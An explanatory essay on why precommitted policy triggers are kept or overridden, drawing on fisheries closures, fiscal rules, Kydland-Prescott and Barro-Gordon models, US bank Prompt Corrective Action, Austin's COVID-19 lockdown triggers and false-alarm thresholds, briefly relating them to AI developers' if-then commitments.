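# Why precommitted triggers hold or get overridden: lessons from fisheries, nuclear, fiscal, public-health and financial rules, and what they mean for AI

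## What a precommitted trigger is and why it is tempting to break

A precommitted trigger is an advance promise to respond in a stated way if a measure crosses a stated line. Public bodies use such promises widely. A fisheries ministry may promise to close a fishing ground if the stock falls below a limit, an exchange to halt trading if share prices drop by a set percentage in a day, and a finance ministry to cut spending if the deficit passes a ceiling. Sometimes the line is crossed years later, when different people are in charge. Some of these promises are then kept, but others are broken for reasons that are fairly similar across fields.

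Many governments have fiscal rules, which limit their own borrowing and spending. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) cites an International Monetary Fund count of 7 countries with such rules in 1990 and 80 in 2009. Of those 80, 60 limited the deficit, 60 the debt and 25 spending, so many countries had several limits at once. A limit becomes a full trigger only when the law also specifies what the government must do after crossing it.

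Developers of artificial intelligence have made promises of the same kind, called if-then commitments. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must delay release or further development until specified safeguards are in place. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, gives the example of a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards in that example protect against users who try to extract such advice and against theft of the model.

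### The parts of a trigger

Under a hypothetical rule, the fisheries minister closes a cod fishery for the following season if its spawning stock falls below 100,000 tonnes.

The indicator is the quantity the rule refers to, here the spawning stock, which is the total weight of fish old enough to breed. Nobody can weigh the stock directly, so scientists estimate it from survey catches and landings, which takes judgement even before anyone applies the rule. The threshold is the value at which the response is due, here 100,000 tonnes. The determination is the official finding of whether the stock has crossed the threshold. Somebody has to make that finding on some date and from some version of the estimate, and until they do, the minister has no duty to act. The mandated response is the closure.

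The last part is the override route, the way of avoiding the closure. It may be an escape clause, a provision that suspends the rule under stated conditions. Even without one, the minister can leave the order unsigned, ask the scientists to recalculate, or bring a bill to parliament. The default, which is what happens if nobody makes a decision, also matters a lot. If the minister does nothing, the boats may stay in port or sail, depending on how the rule is drafted.

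Adherence means carrying out the mandated response, in full and on time, once the indicator crosses the threshold. For the cod rule, and for triggers generally, the possible outcomes are these:

- Carried out: the ministry closes the fishery for the whole of the next season.
- Carried out late: the closure comes, but a season or more after it was due.
- Waived by procedure: the minister invokes the escape clause, meets its conditions and keeps the fishery open.
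- Redefined: officials change the indicator, the threshold or the method of estimation, and the stock no longer counts as below the line.
- Ignored: the stock is below the line and the boats sail, without any legal act to excuse them.
- Repealed: the legislature removes the rule.
- Never tested: the stock stays above 100,000 tonnes.

One episode can pass through several of these. For example, a waiver may expire and a late closure may follow. The boundaries between them are also blurred. Halac and Yared contrast countries whose formal escape clauses let them suspend a fiscal rule temporarily with France and Germany, which abandoned theirs "less formally" in 2003. The latter is closer to ignoring a rule than to waiving it, though setting a rule aside publicly, with reasons, differs from doing so silently.

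A trigger is hardest to judge when its threshold has never been reached. The fish stock may have stayed healthy by luck, which is no evidence that the ministry would have closed the fishery. Or the trigger may have worked without firing, because the fleet's owners believed the ministry would enforce the closure and limited their catch.

Whether people adhered to a trigger and whether they decided well are separate questions. Suppose the survey ship trawled with a torn net and the estimate came out far too low. A minister who learns of this and keeps the fishery open makes a good decision by overriding the trigger, whereas closing it anyway would adhere to the trigger but put crews out of work for nothing. Even a justified override can do harm later if fleet owners conclude that the next closure is negotiable too.

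### Time inconsistency

Economists usually explain the temptation to break a sensible promise as time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best in advance is no longer the preferred choice when the time to act comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the argument its standard form.

Suppose there are two periods. The government picks a policy in each, π₁ and π₂. The public makes a decision in each, x₁ and x₂, and everyone agrees on a measure of social welfare, S, which depends on all four. The public's first decision depends partly on the policy it expects in the second period. When that period arrives, x₁ lies in the past, and a government looking for the best π₂ treats x₁ as a fact. A government that could settle both policies at the start would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁. The condition for its best choice therefore contains an additional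 term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

This is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier conduct, multiplied by the effect of a change in that conduct on welfare. The plan made in advance and the choice made on the day coincide only if one of these effects is zero, meaning that either people's earlier conduct does not depend on what they expect the government to do, or a change in that conduct does not affect welfare.

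Kydland and Prescott illustrate the point with houses on a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but if people do build, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the cost. People who know this will build, and the government will then protect them. Announcing that it will never pay for levees won't deter them, because without a law against building they have no reason to believe it. Patents pose the same problem in reverse. Once an invention exists, welfare is highest if everyone may copy it freely, but if the government allowed this every time, there would soon be few new inventions.

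Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if each period's choice is the best available, given what has already happened and that later governments will choose in the same way. Despite the name, the consistent policy is the one without commitment, and it is usually the worse one. The government in the model weighs the whole future effect of each decision, so short-sightedness is not the cause. "It is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently," they write, but no mechanism makes tomorrow's policymakers weigh the effect of their choices on what people do today. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result needs little conflict, since it arises even in a society of identical households.

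Milton Friedman's older case for rules was different. It rested on the authorities not knowing how large the effects of their actions would be or when they would come. Better forecasting would weaken that argument but not Kydland and Prescott's, which assumes a government that already knows the size and timing of its effects. Kydland and Prescott also argue that the public needs only some idea of how the government will react to changed conditions, so their argument can hold even if people forecast policy poorly.

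### Where the temptation comes from

The flood-plain problem arises when people act on how they expect the government to respond. It applies to fisheries because boat owners form such expectations. If they think the minister will relent, they keep borrowing to buy boats. When the stock falls below the trigger level, the port then has more crews and more debt than it would have had if owners had believed in the closure, which makes the closure more painful.

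Promises can also fail with no audience, when the costs fall now and the benefits come later, if the decision-maker gives extra weight to the present. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, represent this with a number β between 0 and 1, which multiplies all later benefits at the moment of choice but not beforehand. Ordinary discounting doesn't have this effect, because a minister who values each year at a constant fraction of the year before makes the same comparison in advance as on the day. Suppose a closure costs 10 in the season it happens and brings later benefits worth 12. A year ahead, the minister compares 12 with 10 and signs the rule. On the day, with β at 0.7, the benefits count for only 8.4, so the minister looks for a way to avoid the closure.

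Turnover in office has the same effect as impatience. Halac and Yared point out that one can read β as the probability that a policymaker will still be part of the government in later periods. A minister with a 70 per cent chance of being there when the fish return faces the same calculation as the impatient minister above, even without being impatient. A successor may not have made the promise, but takes all the political damage from keeping it. Halac and Yared also cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv that when members of a group have different preferences, any method of combining them that respects unanimity and makes nobody a dictator yields time-inconsistent choices. This holds even if every member is consistent alone.

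The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Boat owners' doubt would fade if they saw the ministry keep its word. Public confidence in the present minister does little to address turnover, which is a reason to put the rule beyond the next minister's reach.

### The inflation example

Much of this theory comes from work on monetary policy. Employers and workers agree on wages with some rate of inflation in mind. If prices then rise faster than they expected, firms hire more and unemployment falls for a while. If everyone foresaw the rise, wages already allow for it and unemployment stays where it was. A government that thinks unemployment is too high can therefore gain from surprise inflation. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1981) explain that even a government that shares the public's aims might think so, because income tax and unemployment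 benefits hold employment below its efficient level. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. The United States had about $1 trillion of public debt outstanding in 1981, and in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983) Barro and Gordon estimate that each percentage point of surprise inflation cut its real value by about $10 billion.

A simplified version of the cost function in the 1981 paper puts numbers on the temptation:

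loss = p² + a(p − e − k)²

Here p is inflation in per cent, e is the inflation people expected, and k is the surprise inflation needed to bring unemployment down to the level the government wants. (Barro and Gordon instead use k for the target unemployment rate as a share of the natural rate.) The first term is the loss from inflation itself. The second is the loss from missing the employment target, and a is its weight. Let a be 0.5 and k be 4.

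If the government promises zero inflation, the public believes it and the government keeps the promise, then p and e are both 0. Unemployment is still too high, so the loss is 0.5 × 16 = 8.

Suppose the government takes the expectation of zero inflation as given and chooses the best rate on the day. For any expected rate e, the loss is smallest when inflation is (e + 4)/3. With e at 0, that rate is 1.33, and the loss falls to 1.78 + 3.56, or 5.33. By the agreed measure, breaking the promise therefore leaves society as a whole better off.

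People who understand this will not expect zero inflation. If they expect 1.33 per cent, the government's best choice rises to 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it rises to 1.93. This continues until people expect 2 per cent and the government's best choice is also 2 per cent. Inflation then surprises no one, so unemployment is the same as it would have been under the rule, but the country has 2 per cent inflation. The loss is 4 + 8 = 12.

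| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps a rule that people believe | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| The government surprises people once | 0 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| The government uses its discretion and everyone foresees it | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| The government keeps a rule that nobody believes | 2 | 0 | 18 |

The bottom row follows from the same formula. When people expect 2 per cent inflation and the government holds it at zero, inflation is lower than expected and the government suffers a loss of 18. A government loses most by keeping a promise when nobody believed it, so doubt about a trigger can bring about the override that people expected.

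The government may keep the rule to protect its reputation. In their 1983 paper, Barro and Gordon assume that after a breach the public expects the discretionary rate for one period and then trusts the government again. They call the gain from breaking the rule the temptation, and the discounted loss from the public's distrust the enforcement. In the worked example, the temptation is 8 − 5.33 = 2.67, and the loss one period later is 12 − 8 = 4 before discounting. The rule holds if the government values the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one.

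That result depends on the shape of the loss function. In Barro and Gordon's own 1983 version, each point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit, and the temptation to abandon zero inflation equals the undiscounted penalty, so any discounting defeats the rule. A laxer rule can still hold. If q is the value the government puts on the next period relative to this one, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times the discretionary rate. That is about 5 per cent of the discretionary rate when q is 0.9 and a third of it when q is 0.5. This promise is worse than zero inflation would be if that rule held, but much better than no promise. When q is 0.5, it removes eight-ninths of the loss from discretion.

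Several weaknesses of reputation matter more for triggers than for inflation. Barro and Gordon expect reputation to fail in emergencies such as wars, when the gain from breaking a rule is large and the future counts for less, and many triggers fire in emergencies. Reputation also stops working in their model if the relationship has a known last period, and they concede that the theory does not settle how long a loss of trust lasts. A central bank faces its choice again every few weeks, but a fish stock may fall below its limit only once in a generation, so a ministry has little chance to build a reputation for keeping its word.

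In this example, a binding promise is worth the difference between 8 and 12, before any expense. Barro and Gordon state in the 1981 paper that they leave out the cost of setting up and enforcing the commitment. Their model shows why a government would want to bind itself, but assumes that it has a way to do so.

### The case against rigid rules

A rule simple enough for people to write and check gives up some useful freedom to respond to events. *Inflationary Finance under Discretion and Rules* (Barro, 1982) distinguishes such rules from fully contingent ones, which prescribe an action for every circumstance. Halac and Yared note that no fiscal constitution can spell out what to do after every possible shock. Similarly, the cod rule has no provision for a war that cuts off other food supplies, or for a disease that will kill most of the cod whether or not anyone catches them.

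If the people who write a rule can foresee a circumstance and outsiders can verify it, the remedy is to provide for it in the rule. Amador and colleagues note that if outsiders could verify the relevant shocks, a contract could depend on them, avoid the temptation altogether and achieve the best result. But a contract cannot depend on information that only the decision-maker has. If a minister reports that the ports cannot survive a closed season, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the minister is right or exaggerating.

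A simple case in their paper shows how temptation and private information trade off. Suppose the need for spending is either ordinary or urgent, present spending is twice as valuable when the need is urgent, and only the minister knows which it is. If the bias toward the present is mild (β close to 1), the minister can choose freely between two budgets, because in an ordinary year the larger one is not worth the sacrifice later. With a stronger bias, the choice is still worth offering, but the larger budget has to exceed what an urgent year warrants. Once β falls below one half, a biased minister in an ordinary year wants money more than an unbiased minister would in an urgent one. Separating honest claims from dishonest ones would then do more harm than good, so the best rule imposes the same budget in both kinds of year.

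When there are many possible levels of need, the best arrangement always includes a limit. In the savings problem that Amador and colleagues study, the limit is a minimum level of saving, and in their application to public finance it is a cap on spending. Beyond a certain point the decision-maker asks for more than any genuine need could justify, so removing the choice there loses no useful information. The limit should be tighter when the temptation is stronger. A limit alone is enough for some distributions of need, but for others a more complicated scheme does better. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) reaches a similar result for central banks. The best rule is a legal cap on inflation, with the bank free to act as it sees fit below the cap. The bank should have less discretion as time inconsistency grows relative to the importance of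 its private information, and none where the inconsistency is severe and the information unimportant.

These results support the form that triggers already take. Officials can manage the fishery as they like while the stock is above 100,000 tonnes, but they lose that discretion once it falls below that level.

In Halac and Yared's analysis, whether a government wants to rewrite the best rule depends on whether shocks persist. When shocks are independent from year to year, a government that reconsiders the rule before the next shock has no wish to change it. When shocks persist, as fiscal shocks tend to, the rule that is best at the outset deters false claims of need partly by threatening a government that spends heavily today with excessively lax limits tomorrow. That prospect is worse for a government whose needs are actually low. But tomorrow's government will want to replace the lax limits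 with sensible ones, so the rule that is best in advance can itself be time-inconsistent. A simple debt limit that depends only on current debt and the latest shock gives up some of the benefit but leaves less reason to renegotiate.

### When a fixed trigger beats judgement on the day

Halac and Yared note that full commitment is the best policy when there is no private information, and full discretion is best when there is no bias toward the present. Most real cases have some of both, and the second half of Barro and Gordon's 1983 paper allows a rough comparison. In their model, the benefit of surprise inflation varies from period to period, and the government sees its current value before acting, but the public has to form expectations without seeing it. Write m for the average benefit and s for its standard deviation, and set the weight on the harm from inflation to 1. The loss is 0 in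 every period under a rigid promise of zero inflation, and the expected loss under discretion is (m² − s²)/2. The rigid rule is therefore better when m exceeds s, that is, when the average temptation is larger than the typical swing in circumstances.

When m is 2 and s is 1, discretion brings an expected loss of 1.5, so the rigid rule is better. If s is 3 instead, discretion brings an expected gain of 2.5 and is better than the rigid rule. A contingent rule, under which inflation varies with circumstances but averages zero, beats both, with gains of 0.5 and 4.5. But it cannot work if outsiders are unable to check the circumstances, because the government could then call every year exceptional. The government must also keep a further promise, to accept unpleasantly low inflation in quiet years so that it has room in bad ones.

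These figures come from a small model of monetary policy and should not be applied to fisheries or deficits, but the comparison behind them does apply. A fixed trigger works better when the people who must act will predictably want to delay, others are making decisions now based on what they expect those people to do, and outsiders can verify the facts that would justify an exception, so the rule can name them. Judgement on the day works better when the hazard is unfamiliar, the threshold is largely a guess, and the official in charge has little to gain from delay and knows much that the rule's writers could not have known. For cases in between, the models suggest a limit that leaves officials free to use their judgement on the safe side of it, and an override that carries some penalty for the user, so that a minister will use it in a real emergency but not out of ordinary reluctance to act.

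## Choosing what to measure: early and late indicators

A limit is useful only if the indicator crosses it while there is still time to act. Scientists or accountants need time to produce a reading, officials need time to determine whether the limit has been crossed, and the response needs time to work, and the hazard may grow throughout. Leading indicators move before the harm begins. If a trigger is instead tied to a lagging indicator, which moves only once the harm is under way, much of the time available to act has passed before the limit is crossed.

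### What delay costs

Suppose a hazard doubles every d days, and L days pass between the event that a reading describes and the moment the response takes effect. In that time the hazard doubles L/d times, so it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If d is 5 and L is 10, the hazard doubles twice, to four times the reading. A city that can cope with 400 new patients a day must therefore act at 100. In general, the threshold should be the tolerable level divided by 2^(L/d).

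Because the delay and the doubling time are in the exponent, small errors in either matter. If the delay is 15 days instead of 10, the threshold has to fall from a quarter of the tolerable level to an eighth. If the hazard doubles every four days instead of five, it grows 5.7-fold in ten days instead of fourfold. Smoothing the data also adds delay. When a quantity doubles every five days, its seven-day average is about 31 per cent below the latest daily figure, equivalent to nearly three more days of lag. The formula assumes steady doubling, which no hazard keeps up for ever. If a hazard grows by a fixed amount each day, a fixed margin below the tolerable level is enough.

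### Prompt Corrective Action

American bank regulation has tested a lagging indicator, bank capital, on a large scale. *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, put the deposit insurance funds' losses in the banking crisis of the 1980s at more than $125 billion. Critics blamed regulators for acting too late and too gently. Congress responded in 1991 with Prompt Corrective Action, a rule that requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is, roughly, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors, or the fund that insures them, lose anything.

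The table combines the tiers listed in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) with the main consequences in the statute, taken from the text on govinfo. The first two ratios divide capital by assets weighted by risk. Tier 1 capital is the narrower measure of capital and consists mainly of shareholders' equity. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by unweighted assets.

| Tier | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage | Main consequences |
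|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No dividend or management fee that would leave the bank undercapitalised (applies to every tier) |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Regulators can restrict deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days; limits on growth; prior approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business |
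| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulators must take at least one stronger step, such as forcing a share sale or merger, capping deposit rates or dismissing managers; executives need approval for bonuses and pay rises |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | | No payments on subordinated debt after 60 days; closure or a documented alternative within 90 days |

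A bank that fails any one of the three tests falls below the adequately capitalised tier. The levels have changed little since, but for national banks the top tier now requires 8 per cent tier 1 capital instead of 6 (eCFR, the online federal rulebook).

The bottom tier has the strictest deadline. Within 90 days of a bank entering it, the regulator must appoint a receiver to take over the bank, or a conservator if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. The regulator can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator records why that course would work better. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the tier, the regulator must appoint a receiver. A profitable or recovering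 bank is exempt if it meets several further conditions and the heads of both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail.

This trigger is well designed in most respects, with numerical thresholds, stated responses and closure as the default. Few banks failed in the prosperous years after 1991, so it had no serious test until the financial crisis. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three tiers. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund. Only 30 had recovered. All 270 failures cost the fund money, although the law was meant to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for the 25 banks that failed without ever triggering the rule. After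 adjusting for the banks' prior condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the process, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Widespread override does not explain this result. A joint review by the banking agencies' inspectors general, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, but that a framework based on capital had inherent limits. When borrowers stop paying, a bank's earnings and the quality of its loans deteriorate first, and its capital falls only when it records the losses. Nearly half of the failed banks had spent two quarters or less in the undercapitalised tiers. Of the 270 failed banks that triggered the rule, 108 skipped the undercapitalised tier and entered at one of the two below it, so the milder steps meant for that tier had no chance to work.

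Earlier signs were available. At the end of 2007, loans in arrears or default and repossessed property made up 3.2 per cent of assets at banks that later failed and 1 per cent at comparable healthy banks. By mid-2009 the figures had risen to 11.3 and 3.0 per cent. GAO also built a statistical model from measures such as earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities and unstable funding. Using data from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20 per cent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without triggering the rule, against about 3 per cent for healthy banks.

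Regulators had also noticed the trouble. They had put more than four-fifths of a sample of 252 failed banks on a watch list within the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But nothing obliged them to act on the list, and they often did not. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. The proportion fell to about 22 per cent for later failures, so regulators learned during the crisis.

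The weakness was known when Congress wrote the law. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, published in 1991, had found that regulators acted on falling capital and neglected what was causing it to fall. It called for tripwires tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress included standards for management, loan quality and earnings in a separate section, but regulators made little use of that section, which mostly permits them to act, whereas the capital rule requires them to.

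The late trigger still has some value. Federal regulators told GAO that the rule empowers state regulators to close critically undercapitalised banks, often when others are pressing them hard to wait. The 90 days also give buyers time to inspect the bank's assets, which FDIC officials say raises their bids. And many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, a benefit that a count of failures does not include.

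The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 exposed the same weakness. The bank held large deposits from technology companies, most of them above the insured limit, and had invested heavily in long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, but accounting rules allowed the bank to leave most of the loss out of its regulatory capital. On 8 March it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. It had counted as well capitalised throughout, so the rule had never required anyone to act, and the rule's 90-day deadline would have been too slow for a run that took a day. In 2011, GAO had observed that the banks that failed without triggering the rule may have had more capital than the others but fewer assets they could sell quickly, or less stable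 funding.

### Hospital admissions in Austin

Austin, Texas, ordered residents to stay at home on 24 March 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19, an epidemic that was doubling within days. *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*, the modelling behind that order, projected that waiting two weeks would bring the peak in healthcare demand forward by four weeks and leave the area short of intensive care beds. When Texas began lifting restrictions on 1 May, the city needed to choose a trigger for bringing them back.

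In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) looked for the trigger that would keep hospitals within capacity with the fewest days of lockdown. Their model divides the area's 2.2 million people into ten groups by age and medical risk, and moves them through stages of infection, illness, hospital treatment, and recovery or death. They fitted it to local hospital data from March and April. In the simulations, the area switches between a relaxed state, in which transmission is 40 per cent below its original level, and a lockdown, in which it is 90 per cent below. The model also assumes that shielding cuts high-risk people's chance of infection by 95 per cent.

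The indicator was the seven-day average of new COVID-19 admissions. Confirmed cases depended on how many tests were available and who could get them, while deaths came later than admissions. Admissions lag behind infections, but they change before the total number of patients in hospital, which the city had to control. The best policy was to lock down when the average passed a trigger of 80 a day until the end of September 2020, and 215 a day after that. The city would reopen once admissions fell below the trigger and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60 per cent of the roughly 3,240 beds available for them.

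| Policy, with 95% shielding | Days of lockdown to September 2021 | Expected deaths | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent lockdown | 555 | 81 | Within capacity |
| No lockdown after 1 May 2020 | 38 | 2,957, before counting deaths from lack of care | 80% over capacity at the peak |
| Lockdown triggered at 80, later 215, admissions a day | 135 | 2,929 | Within capacity |

In the main forecast, admissions pass 80 in mid-June but the number of patients in hospital doesn't peak until late July, which is why the threshold has to be so low. The threshold is higher for later months, probably because of immunity. With fewer people left to infect, an outbreak grows more slowly, d is longer, and the city can wait. A threshold can also be too cautious. Locking down at an arbitrary 50 admissions a day would also have protected the hospitals, but it would have added more than 150 days of lockdown.

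The trigger protects hospitals, and Duque and colleagues stress that it does not minimise deaths. The thresholds depend heavily on the shielding assumption. If shielding cuts transmission to vulnerable people by only 80 per cent, the thresholds have to fall to 30 and later 110 admissions a day, lockdowns last 346 days on average and expected deaths rise to 6,527. The thresholds are less sensitive to people being less careful than expected in the relaxed periods.

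These are simulations, but Austin did adopt such a system, with five stages so that it could tighten restrictions gradually. According to *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, the main hospital groups cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200 in October 2020, and the modellers lowered the triggers for the two strictest stages. Austin entered the strictest stage on 23 December, in line with the revised triggers, and left it on 9 February 2021. The city acted on its indicator that winter, though the modellers had always intended the triggers to guide officials, not bind them. An outbreak confined to one nursing home, for example, might raise admissions without justifying a lockdown.

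### The price of an early signal

An early indicator is meant to signal harm before it happens, which leaves more room for error and argument than a late indicator does. One example is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between the ratio of private borrowing to national income and that ratio's long-run trend. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed that banks build up additional capital when lending grows unusually fast, with the gap as the guide.

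Nobody observes the trend, so statisticians have to estimate it. The committee's method, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, chooses the trend values μ that minimise

Σ(c_t − μ_t)² + λ Σ[(μ_{t+1} − μ_t) − (μ_t − μ_{t−1})]²

where c is the actual ratio. The first sum penalises a trend that strays from the data and the second penalises one that bends, with λ setting how smooth it must be. In the middle of a series, later observations help to show whether a rise in credit was a boom or a lasting change. At the end of the series those observations do not exist yet, and the end is where a regulator needs the answer.

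Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the gaps that American officials would have calculated at the time with those calculated from data up to the end of 2010, using several methods to estimate the ratio's trend. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself, and for most methods the early estimate had the wrong sign 25 to 40 per cent of the time. Nearly all the revision came from changes in the estimated trend rather than corrections to the credit and GDP figures.

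They then supposed that regulators would demand extra capital whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its historical range. Later data confirmed that signal at most 40 per cent of the time, and almost never with some methods. Several methods would have given false alarms between 2001 and 2003, when tighter capital requirements would have held back lending after a recession. A straight-line trend gave steadier readings, with the wrong sign only about a tenth of the time, but it fits the data poorly and can produce false cycles. A bank contesting the decision could therefore choose among several respectable methods that give different results. This evidence is from the United States, and the gap gave useful advance warning of past crises in Britain, so the indicator may work better in some countries than others.

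Canadian scientists made the opposite error with northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, overestimating the stock for much of the 1980s. They reconstructed it from the ages of the fish that boats had landed, a method that becomes reliable for a given year only after most of that year's fish have passed through the fishery. For the current year they relied partly on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, which stayed high as the stock shrank because the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals and the fleets were getting better at finding them. Research survey results varied erratically from year to year, and inshore fishermen complained of poor catches while offshore companies reported good ones, so anyone who opposed a lower quota had evidence to cite. By the time the government closed the fishery in July 1992, the stock had collapsed.

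### Combining an early and a late indicator

Bank regulators had an early signal that nobody had to act on and a late one that required action only after most of the damage was done. A better design attaches an obligation to both signals and makes it stronger for the more reliable one. The early signal should require preparation that does little harm if the alarm is false, and the late signal, which is harder to dispute, should require the more drastic response.

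In the cod rule from the previous section, a survey that finds few young fish might oblige the ministry to draft the closure order, arrange income support for crews and commission a second survey. The closure itself would still depend on the spawning stock falling below 100,000 tonnes. Preparation can also allow a higher late threshold. Suppose it cuts the delay before the response takes effect from ten days to five. A hazard that doubles every five days then grows twofold during the delay instead of fourfold, so the threshold can be half the tolerable level instead of a quarter. The people whom the response burdens will then face it less often.

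The early stage has to be compulsory too, or it becomes another watch list. GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider additional triggers that would require early and forceful action, and 26 of the 28 specialists who answered its question about a trigger based on loan quality thought it would help. The difficulty is deciding how forceful the action should be. If the model's estimate of a 20 per cent risk of failure is right, four out of five banks with that score will survive the year. That risk can justify an inspection or a ban on dividends much more easily than closure.

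When harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond to the late indicator, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, the early indicator has to trigger at least some of the costly response, such as requiring the bank to hold more cash or rely less on uninsured deposits. Whoever writes the rule has to accept that some sound banks will bear that cost.

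## Setting the threshold: false alarms and missed warnings

A false alarm is when a trigger fires without a real hazard, and a miss is when a hazard arrives without the trigger firing. With the same indicator, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by adding to the other. For example, a more sensitive threshold in an early-warning rule for banks catches more of the banks that will fail, but it also burdens more that would have survived.

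### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for when a warning justifies action. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, applies it to a manager who decides each winter evening whether to salt a town's roads. Salting costs $1,000. If the manager leaves the roads unsalted and they freeze, the penalty is $6,000. When the probability of freezing is p, doing nothing costs $6,000 × p on average, so salting is cheaper once p exceeds 1,000/6,000, or about 17 per cent. In general, officials should act when

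p > C/L

where C is the cost of the response and L is the loss it avoids. L is often smaller than the whole harm, because few responses prevent all of it. The statistical model in the previous section gave some banks a 20 per cent chance of failing within a year. Under the cost-loss rule, that justifies any step costing less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent.

Following the rule can mean acting on alarms that are mostly false. Suppose a hazard is present on 2 per cent of the occasions when officials test for it. The test detects 90 per cent of hazards, but also gives a positive result on 10 per cent of harmless occasions. Out of 1,000 occasions, 20 are hazardous and the test catches 18. The other 980 are harmless, and the test raises a false alarm on 98 of them. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or 15.5 per cent, are real.

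If a response costs a twentieth of the loss it avoids, officials should act whenever the probability of the hazard is above 5 per cent, so they should respond to every alarm. Suppose a response costs 1 and an unprevented hazard costs 20. Responding to all 116 alarms costs 116 and the two missed hazards cost 40, for a total of 156. Never responding costs 400, and responding on all 1,000 occasions costs 1,000.

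Now suppose officials can choose a stricter threshold, which catches only 70 per cent of the hazards but halves the false alarms.

| Out of 1,000 occasions | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms | 98 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15.5% | 22.2% |
| Total cost if an unprevented hazard costs 20 | 156 | 183 |
| Total cost if an unprevented hazard costs 10 | 136 | 123 |

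The strict threshold is more accurate, but it costs more when the loss is 20 times the cost of responding. Moving to the sensitive threshold adds 53 alarms, of which 4 (7.5 per cent) are real. That is above the 5 per cent needed to justify responding when the loss is 20 times the cost, but below the 10 per cent needed when it is 10 times. Whoever sets a threshold should therefore look at the alarms that a small change would add or remove, because the average over all alarms can mislead.

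The base rate matters just as much. If the hazard is present on 0.2 per cent of occasions instead of 2 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of the same test's alarms are real, and a response costing a twentieth of the loss is no longer worthwhile. For hazards that have never occurred, both the base rate and the threshold that depends on it are guesses. The rule also uses the average loss, which makes it too lenient if a single loss would be beyond recovery.

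### Whether false alarms wear out compliance

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. False alarms are expensive even if everyone obeys them. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under warnings, worth $2.7 billion. The greater worry is that people who have sheltered for nothing will ignore the next warning, in which case the cost-loss rule understates the harm of a false alarm.

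The best-known evidence for this is *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which used a regression to compare casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, holding other influences constant. Where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado followed) was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. The evidence is indirect because casualty records do not show who heard a warning and ignored it.

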